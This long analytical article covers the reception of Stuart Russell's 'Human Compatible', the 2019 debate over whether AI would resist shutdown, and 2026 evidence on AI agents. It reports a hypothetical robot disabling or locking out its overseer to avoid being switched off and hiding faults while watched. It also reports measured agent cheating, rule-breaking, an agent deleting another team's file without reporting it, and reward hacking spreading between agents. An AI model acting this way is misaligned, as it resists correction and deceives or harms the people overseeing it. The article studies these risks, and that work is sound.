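On this account, Harriet could learn medicine, stay as capable as ever and still lose her influence because nobody would need her work. Russell's cultural remedy would not help her much. The argument assumes people will fail to protect themselves with their votes and property while they still have them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that protection to weaken too, since a state that gets its revenue from AI companies depends less on its citizens, and those companies can use their wealth to influence its laws.

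## How reviewers and general readers received the book

Several reviewers discussed misuse and enfeeblement without first explaining what an assistance game is. Jim Hahn's review in Library Journal describes the misuse chapter as a keystone and never mentions the three principles. John Gilbey, who teaches computer science at Aberystwyth University, ended his review in Times Higher Education (12 December 2019) with Forster's *The Machine Stops* and Russell's call for a cultural remedy. He called the book "timely, vivid" and its position a well-argued middle ground, though "far from a road map".

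### Praise and doubts in the press

Most early reviews were favourable. Richard Waters of the Financial Times (18 October 2019) praised the book's "bracing intellectual rigour" and dry humour. Ian Sample of the Guardian (24 October) found it convincing and called it "the most important book on AI this year". Kirkus Reviews thought it made a strong case for planning ahead, but warned that some readers would struggle with the detailed explanations.

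Matthew Hutson reviewed *Human Compatible* in the Wall Street Journal on 19 November, together with Melanie Mitchell's *Artificial Intelligence*. Mitchell had attacked Russell's argument in the New York Times less than three weeks earlier. Hutson most enjoyed the philosophy, including the question of whether a person is a single self with coherent desires.

In the Sunday Times on 6 October, two days before publication, James McConnachie called the book "not quite the popular book that AI urgently needs". He found the technical parts too difficult and the philosophical parts too easy. He also called the book fascinating and significant, and the publisher's listing for the paperback quotes only those words from his review.

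Steven Poole (2019) reviewed the book for the Spectator in *Could AI enslave humanity before it destroys it entirely?*, alongside Tom Chivers's account of the Rationalists, an internet community preoccupied with AI risk. Poole repeated a sceptic's suggestion that the Rationalists might be a "sex cult", but clearly distinguished Russell from the group. He thought Russell's wide reading in literature and philosophy made his arguments richer than those of the average Silicon Valley guru.

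In *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, a review for *Physics Today*, Kanta Dihal (2020) admired the book's clarity and jokes but objected to its subject. She argued that too many people were writing about superintelligence instead of more pressing problems such as algorithmic injustice. She also wanted more about what AI was already doing well, such as improving weather forecasts. She considered catastrophic warming or a world war a much greater risk to Russell's children's generation than superintelligence, but gave no estimates of these risks. Her objection concerns how researchers should divide their attention rather than a mistake in Russell's argument. David Leslie's hostile review in *Nature*, like Mitchell's essay, challenged the argument.

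The book also reached publications that rarely review computer science. In the Church Times (29 November 2019), the psychotherapist Mark Vernon recommended it to anyone who wanted to know how AI would change the future. He feared that people who depend on machines will forget what it means to be human. He thought the science behind AI reduces intelligence to decision-making and does not address the imagination of Jane Austen or Bach. Vernon also complained that Russell, who writes that people will need to become "good at being human", gives little sense of what that would involve.

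Group Captain Emma Keith, reviewing the book for the Royal Air Force's *Air and Space Power Review*, kept reading passages aloud to the people around her. She had always assumed that people could rely on an off switch, and had never considered that a machine might stop them from using it.

### What reviewers told readers about the three principles

Reviewers varied widely in how much of Russell's remedy they described. The table shows which of the three principles each review explained. The ten reviews include a March 2020 article on The Next Web, one by AI and Faith, and Scott Alexander's on Slate Star Codex.

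| Review | The machine aims only at what people want | It starts out uncertain what that is | It learns from what people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library Journal | No | No | No |
| Gilbey | No | No | No |
| Dihal | No | No | No |
| Keith | No | No | No |
| Kirkus | Yes | No | No |
| Vernon | Yes | Yes, but as a permanent state | No |
| Poole | Misdescribed | Yes | Yes |
| The Next Web | Yes | Yes | Yes |
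| AI and Faith | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alexander | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The reviewers' mistakes are more revealing than their omissions, some of which are due to limited space. The Library Journal notice is only two paragraphs long, and all three reviews that cover everything appeared on websites.

Poole says, in what he admits is a simplification, that Russell wants machines to have no goals. Russell's machine does have a goal, which is to realise human preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. In the off-switch game, the robot, Robbie, waits for the decision of a human, Harriet, only because its goal is the best outcome for her. Without a goal, it would have no reason to wait or to do anything else.

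Vernon wrote that the machine's idea of what benefits people has to remain unclear, but under Russell's second principle the machine is only *initially* uncertain, and Russell expects it to learn. Vernon also doubted that people could live with such uncertainty, and pointed out that those rich enough to build AI tend to have clearly specified goals. This last point is a good one, because a company that knows it wants more profit may see no reason to pay for a machine that keeps asking what people want.

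Dihal quoted the book's central sentence, in which Russell defines how *beneficial* a machine is by how well it can be expected to serve *our* objectives. She mistook this for his definition of intelligence and found it confusing. Russell defines an intelligent machine in terms of the machine's own objectives, and the book proposes replacing "their objectives" with "our objectives".

Kirkus correctly reported that Russell's machines would ask permission, do trial runs and accept correction, but left out the uncertainty about human preferences that gives them a reason to do these things. A reader of the review could easily conclude that Russell just wants engineers to program machines to obey.

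AI and Faith quoted the principles in full and called the second "especially critical". Its Christian reviewer saw the standard model as a form of hubris, the old wish to be like God. The Next Web used the principles to criticise recommendation systems. Neither asked whether the principles would work. Prospect's 2021 article on Russell's Reith Lectures listed all three, asked "Will that work?" and recalled that most of Asimov's robot stories are about his laws going wrong. It didn't say what might go wrong with Russell's principles before moving on to the idea of studying machines as psychologists study animals.

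### Two readers who looked harder

Alexander gave the fullest explanation, including a benefit that the other reviewers missed. A machine rewarded whenever someone says "thank you" could, if powerful enough, cheat by threatening people until they say it a million times. Researchers call this *wireheading*. Russell's answer is to have the machine treat the thanks as information about the reward, which is Harriet's actual satisfaction.

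Suppose Robbie thinks it equally likely that Harriet is pleased or displeased with his work, and that she thanks him 90% of the time if she is pleased and 10% if she isn't. Hearing her thanks raises the probability that she is pleased from 50% to 90%. If he threatens her, she will thank him either way, so he learns nothing from her thanks about whether she liked his work and has no reason to extort them.

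Alexander was also one of the few reviewers to find a technical problem with the remedy. In an example from the book, Robbie has excellent evidence that Harriet values a paperclip at 80 cents, but she values it that highly only at weekends, and at 12 cents on weekdays. If Robbie's prior leaves out the possibility that the day matters, no amount of evidence will correct him. If it includes every possibility, Alexander argued, Robbie will learn only what a paperclip is worth to Harriet in one exact situation, such as when she is standing in her bedroom at 12:08 a.m. on 14 January.

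Russell's rule that no possible preference should start with zero probability solves only the first problem. To solve the second, Robbie must also favour simple patterns, so that he assumes Monday's price still holds on Tuesday until he sees otherwise, and somebody has to decide which patterns count as simple. Russell writes that no working example exists yet, but that current thinking about machine learning covers the general idea. Alexander found this statement "half-meaningless and half-reassuring".

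Alexander was too generous about the off switch. He wrote that a machine that sees its owner lunge for the switch infers that it must be doing harm and accepts being turned off. In the off-switch game, whether Robbie, the robot, accepts this depends on how often it expects Harriet, the human, to be wrong. Alexander did say that he had skipped "a lot of controversial math", and he referred readers to critics of the approach.

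A Goodreads reviewer called Manny raised broader doubts in November 2020. Manny imagined a robot waiter deciding whether to bring dessert to a diner who has said no, but who hesitated, has slightly high cholesterol and can't stop looking at a neighbour's chocolate mousse. Manny accepted that the method works in simple cases like the off-switch game, but asked whether it would scale to billions of people with their own agendas, and whether preferences mean much if machines can manipulate them. Manny's verdict on Russell's idea was "I'm not sure I believe it, but it's better than anything else I've seen."

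### Too difficult and too easy?

Reviewers disagreed about McConnachie's first complaint. Keith thought the book required no technical knowledge, and Thomas Hemphill called it "very accessible". One early reader on the preview site NetGalley liked the book but found some sections "still beyond me" (*Member Reviews*). Such comments probably understate the difficulty, because people who give up on a book seldom review it.

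A better test of the book's clarity is whether reviewers could explain its proposal afterwards. Dihal thought that readers without a degree in AI could follow Russell's descriptions, and Poole called much of the book "brilliantly clear", yet both got a central idea wrong. The hard part is that a machine can have a definite aim without knowing what would achieve it, and Russell's plain style makes this easy to miss. Mathematics can't be the cause, since the main text contains hardly any. These favourable reviews are some of the best evidence that McConnachie was right to call part of the book difficult.

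McConnachie's second complaint is weaker. He thought Russell had sidestepped the biggest problem, consciousness, which might be crucial if machines are to have purposes of their own. Russell admits that he knows nothing about consciousness, but his argument doesn't need it, because the payoffs in the off-switch game are the same whether or not the robot, Robbie, feels anything.

The complaint is stronger when applied to the book's ethics. Hutson thought Russell treated the subject in depth, but Manny disagreed after reading John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, which he finished soon after reviewing *Human Compatible*. He later said that Russell's version of utilitarianism now looked "particularly brutal". Rawls objected that maximising total welfare can sacrifice some people for the benefit of others. Philosophers have since criticised Russell's first principle at much greater length.

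### Making the risk sound normal

Alexander concluded in his review of 30 January 2020 that the book's existence mattered as well as its content. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been the standard proof that serious people worried about AI, but Bostrom was a philosopher and his book dated from 2014. *Human Compatible* was newer, and its author had written the field's textbook.

Alexander was even more struck by the book's tone. He found Bostrom's book "unabashedly" weird, full of scenarios such as an AI that puts everyone into cryogenic storage, but he could imagine his mother reading Russell's and nodding along without ever being startled. Russell still includes strange material, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec's prediction that "unhuman superminds" will fill cyberspace, but he doesn't dwell on it. He starts with familiar problems such as social media and self-driving cars, explains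 them as machines doing what people said instead of what they wanted, and then argues that more capable machines will have the same fault. His usual example of a superintelligent machine is a robot butler that shops for food and books appointments.

Russell also defends a weaker claim than Bostrom's. He claims only that machines will eventually become smarter than people if technology keeps advancing, and that this might be worth worrying about. His argument doesn't depend on AI improving suddenly or building swarms of tiny robots.

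Alexander wasn't a neutral judge, since Russell cites his blog in the book and ends the chapter Alexander liked best with a passage from it. In that passage, sceptics and believers agree that a couple of bright people should start work on the problem and that nobody should panic. Alexander joked that he couldn't have put it better himself. Dihal quoted the same passage and replied that the emphasis should fall on "a few".

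Other reviewers also found the book's tone measured. Vernon credited Russell with avoiding unnecessary hype, Dihal called the book down-to-earth, and Keith stressed that Russell was "not an outside alarmist". Russell had reason to be careful, as a story of his that Dihal retells shows. At a World Economic Forum meeting, he guessed, strictly off the record, that superintelligence might arrive within his children's lifetime. Less than two hours later, the Daily Telegraph had published the remark with pictures of rampaging Terminator robots.

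Alexander was uneasy about one part of Russell's method, the alarming chapter on misuse, but he also wondered whether Russell had a method at all. Alexander had come to the subject through people who enjoy extreme scenarios and sometimes retreat from them, while Russell had come to it through cautious researchers who accept a strange idea only when the evidence is overwhelming. Russell might therefore just be describing how he changed his own mind.

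### Prizes, readers and the Reith Lectures

In August 2019, before the book went on sale, it was one of 16 titles longlisted for the £30,000 Financial Times and McKinsey Business Book of the Year award, as Shelf Awareness' *Awards* (2019) reported. It did not reach the shortlist, though the publisher's paperback listing describes it as one of the Financial Times's best books of the year. The same listing quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who called it "the most important book I have read in quite some time".

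The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *New Translations of Human Compatible* (2021) lists a Ukrainian edition from 2020 and Turkish, Korean and Japanese editions from 2021. In *Human compatible book review* (2021), the data scientist Robin Lovelace gave the book five out of five and called its description of AI "outstanding and original". By July 2026 the book had 5,121 ratings on Goodreads, averaging about 4.04 out of five. About 76% of the ratings were four or five stars, and fewer than 4% were one or two.

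Russell probably reached many more people through radio. He was the first computer scientist the BBC had chosen to give its Reith Lectures, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021). The fourth lecture, on human control of AI, was due for broadcast on 22 December 2021, according to UKRI's *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives* (2021).

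The World Socialist Movement's website published a summary of Russell's lectures that highlighted his remark that it is silly to blame corporations for maximising profit, because "we're the ones who wrote the rules". The Association for Progressive Communications, which campaigns on internet rights, published a column on whether talk of learning to live with change is a kind of fatalism, starting from the lectures' title, *Living with Artificial Intelligence*.

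In July 2023 Russell testified about AI regulation to a US Senate subcommittee, alongside the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The book had helped make him an obvious witness, but by then ChatGPT had given the senators their own reasons to ask about AI.

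## Researchers who denied the danger in 2019

In 2019, several well-known researchers publicly said that superintelligent AI was no threat. Some doubted that such machines would ever exist, and others doubted that the machines would misunderstand people. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued mainly that people would notice mistakes and correct them. He debated this with Russell in public less than two weeks before *Human Compatible* came out.

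### Horns, elephants and coffee

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador started the argument with *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American on 26 September 2019. They argued that people associate intelligence with a drive to dominate only because the two evolved together in humans. Among our often violent primate ancestors, clever individuals gained status and left more offspring. In their view, intelligence is just a means of reaching goals, and it no more makes an animal want to dominate than horns do. Natural selection gave animals the goal of surviving, but machines have not been through it.

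LeCun and Zador drew their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, and female orangutans don't seek dominance, although males of both species fight over mates. They concluded that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They were more worried about AI weapons, lost jobs and inequality.

Russell objected that a machine doesn't need a drive to dominate to resist interference. When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, Russell replied with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell wrote that it would "necessarily press that button", and called this a simple mathematical observation.

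Suppose Robbie scores 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise, and Harriet will switch him off with probability *p* before he gets there. If he leaves her alone, his expected score is 1 − *p*. If he disables her first, he scores 1. So he disables her whenever *p* is above zero, even at one in a million, although his objective includes neither survival nor power.

### The argument on Facebook

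Pace (2019), in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, preserved the exchange that followed. Yoshua Bengio asked LeCun to respond to the coffee robot, and LeCun gave five reasons not to worry:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to preserve itself, and people can turn it off.
- Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
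- Only someone incompetent would leave out a way to add new safeguards later.
- Even a superintelligent machine is open to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person.
- A second machine, built only to stop the first, would always win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

The second reason adds a penalty to the calculation. If the designers take *c* points off Robbie's score for disabling Harriet, disabling her scores 1 − *c*, so he does it only if *p* is greater than *c*. Since *p* can't be more than 1, a penalty of 1 is always enough, so LeCun's fix is easy for a robot that fetches one cup of coffee. It gets harder as the goal becomes more valuable. If success is worth *V*, Robbie disables Harriet whenever *pV* is greater than *c*. A machine told to make as much money as possible has no upper limit on *V*, so no fixed penalty is sure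 to be large enough.

The penalty also applies only to the action specified. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Harriet will switch Robbie off, and that he can also lock the kitchen door to keep her away from the switch.

| What Robbie does | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 0.5 for disabling Harriet |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves Harriet alone | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Disables her | 1 | 0.5 |
| Locks the door | 1 | 1 |

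With the penalty in place, Robbie locks the door. The designers can penalise that too, but then they have to anticipate what he might try next.

Zador asked who had decided that switching off the human was the best solution. He wrote that a robot that attacked people would risk retaliation, and that one too powerful to fear retaliation could protect itself in countless other ways, such as putting a forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that two plus two is still four even if one of the twos might have been a three. He added that one of the things he wants to avoid is a robot nobody can switch off.

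Zador's point about retaliation is stronger than Russell allowed. If disabling Harriet makes other people stop Robbie with probability *r*, he scores 1 − *r* by disabling her, so he does it only when *p* is greater than *r*. The threat of retaliation would restrain a weak robot. But *r* falls as a machine gets better at avoiding retaliation, so the threat protects people least from the machines that worry Russell most.

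LeCun compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes would kill people, and asked why anyone would leave out the brakes. The AI researcher Francesca Rossi agreed with LeCun that it would be odd to build a robot able to kill people without teaching it that coffee isn't worth a life. She also agreed with Russell that aligning machines with human values was essential and still a research problem, but she was more optimistic that it could be solved, by combining symbolic reasoning with machine learning. When she asked why anyone would build machines that weren't aligned with human values, Russell answered, "That's what we are doing, all the time." Another participant, Richard Mallah, added that there were too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and that companies had strong reasons to sell AI before it was safe enough.

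Bengio then summed up the dispute as a question of whether people could handle errors in a machine's objective, which was not yet clear. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and Russell was not. The figure was only an illustration, but a small disagreement about probability can matter a great deal, because a 0.1% chance of killing nearly eight billion people amounts to nearly eight million deaths on average.

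LeCun's main answer was that people can correct objectives as faults appear. Societies have always done this with education and laws, and he expected it to be much easier with machines, because people can edit a machine's objective directly. He pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his point, since Facebook had changed the objective because it was the wrong one.

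Each of them was partly right about Facebook. Its engineers were neither stupid nor incompetent, yet they put a bad objective into a system that reached billions of people, which undermines LeCun's second reason. They also replaced that objective, which supports his third. But the software could not resist the change. LeCun wrote later in the thread that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous, because each was trained in advance and then carried out its task without regard to the objective. Correcting such software is weak evidence that people could correct a machine able to foresee the correction and prevent it.

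LeCun also suggested that if machines became clever enough to defeat people's attempts to set their objectives, people could build equally clever machines to do it. He compared this to a method in which one neural network learns by trying to satisfy another that judges its output. Bengio, who had helped invent the method, replied that the judging networks tend to be biased and that training against a fixed one doesn't work. The machines LeCun wanted to police the others would also need good objectives.

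Towards the end, LeCun said he thought they agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of an objective, so people must be able to change it, and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a very powerful machine whose objective nobody could change. Bengio answered that as machines and organisations become more powerful, they exploit flaws more easily and do more damage, which leaves less time to react.

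Seven years later, LeCun was as confident as ever, according to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). In CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers* (2026), however, Bengio feared that society wasn't ready for what was coming.

### Would such machines ever come?

Russell had already answered several other sceptics in the book's chapter on the AI debate and in the magazine article based on it. He calls much of what they say "various forms of denial", which is fairer to some than to others.

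Andrew Ng, who led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replies that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. He also thinks Ng chose the wrong comparison, because researchers are already putting huge resources into more capable AI. Russell likens this to planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people will breathe when they arrive.

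Russell's Mars plan is a good answer to Ng, but his asteroid analogy misses half of Ng's point. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, the interview where he made his Mars comparison, Ng said that dangerous AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, too far off for him to know how to work on it productively, whereas astronomers who find an asteroid know what they have to deflect. Russell's research was a better reply, because the 2016 papers gave people a definite problem to study. Ng also didn't want to stop anyone from studying it. According to Fortune (2016), he told a conference in San Francisco that he didn't object to committees on the subject but didn't want to be on one.

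Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so it is meaningless to call a machine "smarter than humans". Russell answers that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, yet they survive only because people allow it. This rebuts the line Russell quotes, but that line is only one of five claims in Kelly's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium. Kelly also argues that no mind can be best at everything, because all engineering involves trade-offs. He doubts that thinking alone can cure cancer, because discoveries depend on experiments.

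Kelly's fourth claim is that intelligence must have a limit, since no other physical quantity is infinite, and he asks what evidence there is that humans haven't already reached it. Russell lists a cruder version of this argument, without naming Kelly, among those that "hardly merit refutation", though Kelly's question deserved an answer. His point about experiments is even stronger, because having to wait for results would slow down any machine, however clever. But people have to wait too, so this wouldn't stop a machine from overtaking them.

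Russell is least fair to AI100, a long-running Stanford study of AI. The *Overview* of its 2016 report states that no "race of superhuman robots" is on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell takes this to mean that serious researchers now believe human-level AI is impossible, and compares them to cancer biologists who announce that they always knew there would never be a cure. But the sentence comes from a paragraph about Hollywood films, contains the word "probably", and introduces a study of life in a typical North American city up to 2030. He is right that the report gives no argument that such robots are probably impossible, a claim that extends well beyond 2030. He then suggests tribalism as the main motive, shortly before he criticises another sceptic, Oren Etzioni, for an ad hominem argument. In November 2026, a Stanford HAI notice in *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reported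 that AI100's third study had found that AI had outrun expectations.

Melanie Mitchell thought in October 2019 that generally intelligent AI would take "many decades, if not centuries". According to the Computing Community Consortium, she said in a 2021 debate with Russell that seven decades of research had shown the problem to be much harder than people expected. Russell told Steven Pinker in 2020 that he was reasonably confident of superintelligent AI by the end of the century, which was later than most experts expected. His argument for starting early depends on how long a solution will take as well as when the machines arrive.

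### Would they misread people?

Mitchell objected mainly to the kind of machine Russell imagines. In her New York Times essay, she argues that human intelligence is a tightly integrated system, and that emotions, desires and a sense of self can't easily be separated from the rest. Even apparent flaws, such as irrational biases, may be part of what makes people generally intelligent. She borrows an example from Douglas Hofstadter, who asked whether a thinking computer could add fast and answered "perhaps not". Neurons also do complicated calculations, but nobody can use those calculations to add up a grocery bill.

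Mitchell argues that nobody will "insert" an objective into a generally intelligent machine. She expects its goals to develop as it lives among people, and common sense and social values to restrain how it pursues them. In her view, a machine that removed the human race to lower carbon dioxide would lack the judgement that general intelligence requires. She admits that she can't prove this.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks had made a similar argument, that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell replies that the machine may understand the problems and still not treat them as problems, because its objective doesn't mention them. A confidence trickster, for example, has to understand what victims want, and uses that knowledge against them. Russell also notes that making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it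 refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

This answers Brooks but only part of Mitchell's case, because she claims that a machine can't become generally intelligent without acquiring human values. The trickster is some evidence against her, but tricksters also grow up among people and share many of their values. Neither she nor Russell could point to an example of a generally intelligent machine.

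Mitchell and Russell returned to the question in that 2021 debate. Its motion called the quest for true AI "one of the great existential risks of our time", according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021). Mitchell said that a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to do a simple task would lack common sense, so it would be wrong to call its intelligence superhuman. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a commentary on the podcast, argues that by "intelligence" Russell meant the ability to influence the future in pursuit of almost any goal, while Mitchell meant something closer to being helpful and understanding. On that reading, renaming the machine won't settle the useful question, which is whether anyone could build one with the ability Russell described but without the qualities Mitchell had in mind.

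David Leslie made a related complaint in his review for *Nature*. In the extracts on Book Marks, he calls Russell's account of intelligence "dizzyingly inconsistent". Leslie argues that Russell defines intelligence as skill at achieving objectives, then nearly admits that this skill isn't enough to explain everything intelligence can do. Leslie also sees no intelligence in the book's examples, such as the robot that cooks the family cat or the AI that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer.

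Those machines are intelligent by Russell's definition, however bad their objectives, and the examples are meant to show why that kind of intelligence isn't enough. Leslie makes a better case when he asks whether skill at achieving objectives could ever grow into the broad ability Russell fears, because the definition alone doesn't show that it could. For Leslie, the "real control problem" is reining in the people who build AI with this definition in mind. Russell also wants them to stop doing this, so the two are closer on that point than the review's tone suggests.

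### Would anyone notice in time?

The psychologist Steven Pinker debated Russell in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). Unlike Mitchell, he accepts that intelligence and goals are independent, and uses this to argue that an intelligent machine need not seek power. He also rejects the argument about self-preservation, pointing out that his iPhone doesn't resist when he drops it into a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings because its goal is to protect the colony. Both examples count against the claim that every system with a goal will protect itself. They don't affect the argument about the coffee robot, because the robot can foresee being switched off, which the phone can't, and being switched off would not serve its goal the way dying serves the bee's.

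Pinker's central objection was that the disaster stories depend on engineers being stupid. He argued that nobody designs a car only to get from A to B as fast as possible, since cars also have brakes, mufflers and catalytic converters. He thought it "self-evidently moronic" to give a machine one vague goal and control of the planet's infrastructure without testing it first. He also called a machine that pursued a single goal "self-evidently unintelligent", which is hard to reconcile with his view that intelligence and goals are independent.

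Russell answered that the number of goals makes no difference, because any set of goals amounts to one ranking of possible futures, and that ranking will always leave something out. No list of human values includes the colour of the sky, because nobody has ever had to choose it, but many people would be very upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

Russell was equally doubtful about testing. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of sums and still missed an arithmetic error. (Russell said it was in multiplication, but the famous fault was in division.) A machine that acts in the world is far harder to test than a chip, because the testers would also have to simulate the world. Pinker made the good point that if the world is too complicated for testers to predict what a machine will do, it is also too complicated for the machine to outwit everybody flawlessly. Russell agreed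 that some fears about superintelligence ignore physics. But a machine wouldn't need perfect foresight to get around people if it had more foresight than they did.

Pinker also thought that worrying about AI did harm. He argued that fear of nuclear power had held back a technology that could help with climate change, and that clever people who study extinction by AI aren't working on pandemics or nuclear war. He objected to multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm, since the same reasoning would justify precautions against "toxic killer gerbils". Russell replied that if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding such gerbils, someone should ask whether that was a good idea. That is a reason to give AI more attention than gerbils, but it doesn't establish how much more, and Russell gave no probability that would help to decide.

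Russell said he didn't find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He thought people would probably get early warnings and would then either restrict the technology or work out how to make it safe. That is close to what LeCun and Pinker expected, and much milder than the book's talk of assuring catastrophe. Russell still disagreed with Pinker about what makes the good outcome likely. Pinker trusted engineering's safety culture, but Russell argued that a safety culture consists of people pointing out how things could fail, so it can't work if they are told that the subject is a distraction.

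The coffee robot example gives one reason to doubt that the warnings will come. Robbie scores 1 − *p* if he leaves Harriet alone, so he can raise his score by making her less likely to switch him off. He could do this by locking the door or by behaving perfectly whenever she is watching. Facebook's engineers could see what their algorithm was doing because it did not account for the possibility that anyone might correct it. A machine that did account for this would have an incentive to hide the faults that LeCun expected people to notice and fix.

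## What AI systems built since 2019 show about the sceptics' claims

In 2019 no machine existed that could settle the argument. By 2026 companies were using *agents*, language models that run programs, search the internet and work for hours on tasks described in ordinary English. Their behaviour is evidence about three of the sceptics' claims: that general machine intelligence is far off, that an intelligent machine would have the common sense not to misread people, and that people can train faults away as they appear.

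### Is general intelligence still far off?

Mitchell's estimate in 2019 was "many decades, if not centuries", and centuries now looks wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The same month, an internal Anthropic model found the core of a method for solving the logic problem 3-SAT faster than a standard assumption of computer science allowed. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model did this without human input. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November.

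Software development has changed as much. Infobae (2026) reports, citing Anthropic's securities filing, that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September. Engineers there increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line.

None of this shows that a machine can do everything people can. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting events, said 2047. The experts' date is 31 years after Mitchell's essay, so "many decades" could still be roughly right. However, the panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's proofs.

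LeCun, who now runs his own company, AMI Labs, has barely changed his view. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reported that he told an audience in Seoul on 12 October that an AI takeover is just science fiction and that current systems aren't clever enough to control humanity. Outside mathematics and software, he said, AI only repeats knowledge that people have already accumulated. He expects gradual progress in many fields rather than the sudden arrival of a superhuman machine. The Berkeley statistician Michael I. Jordan holds a similar view. In an interview by Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term" and thinks it harmful for such talk to dominate public debate.

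Mathematics and software are major exceptions, though. People use both to build AI, so machines that are good at them can speed up the search for what LeCun thinks is missing.

The institute's milestone would settle the question for office work if both sides accepted it in advance. LeCun would presumably also want a physical test, because he thinks robots need a completely new kind of AI before they can do tasks they weren't trained for.

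### Agents that know the rules and break them

Mitchell's case is stronger on common sense. A chatbot trained on human text, unlike the robot that cooked the family cat, has learned what a pet means to its owner without anyone writing that into its objective. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger called most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), though he is still very worried about future ones.

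Mitchell's argument didn't allow for a drawback of learning from human text, which includes many stories about evil machines. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas. They think the models treated the dilemma as the start of a dramatic story and behaved like AIs in science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude.

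Understanding what people want also doesn't guarantee acting on it. The startup Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives each model's average over 25 scenarios. These cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

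| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These estimates are rough. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in rank mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the ranking is far too big to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

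In cybersecurity tests run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), all five models cheated, though the testers hadn't prompted them to. AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules explicitly banned. Misunderstanding the job might explain why an agent deletes another team's file, but it doesn't explain this cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. When the testers asked afterwards, the models called their cheating wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

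Mitchell expected machines to pick up social values by living among people. Agents do seem to pick up standards from those around them, including bad ones. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. The habit carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no teammates' work.

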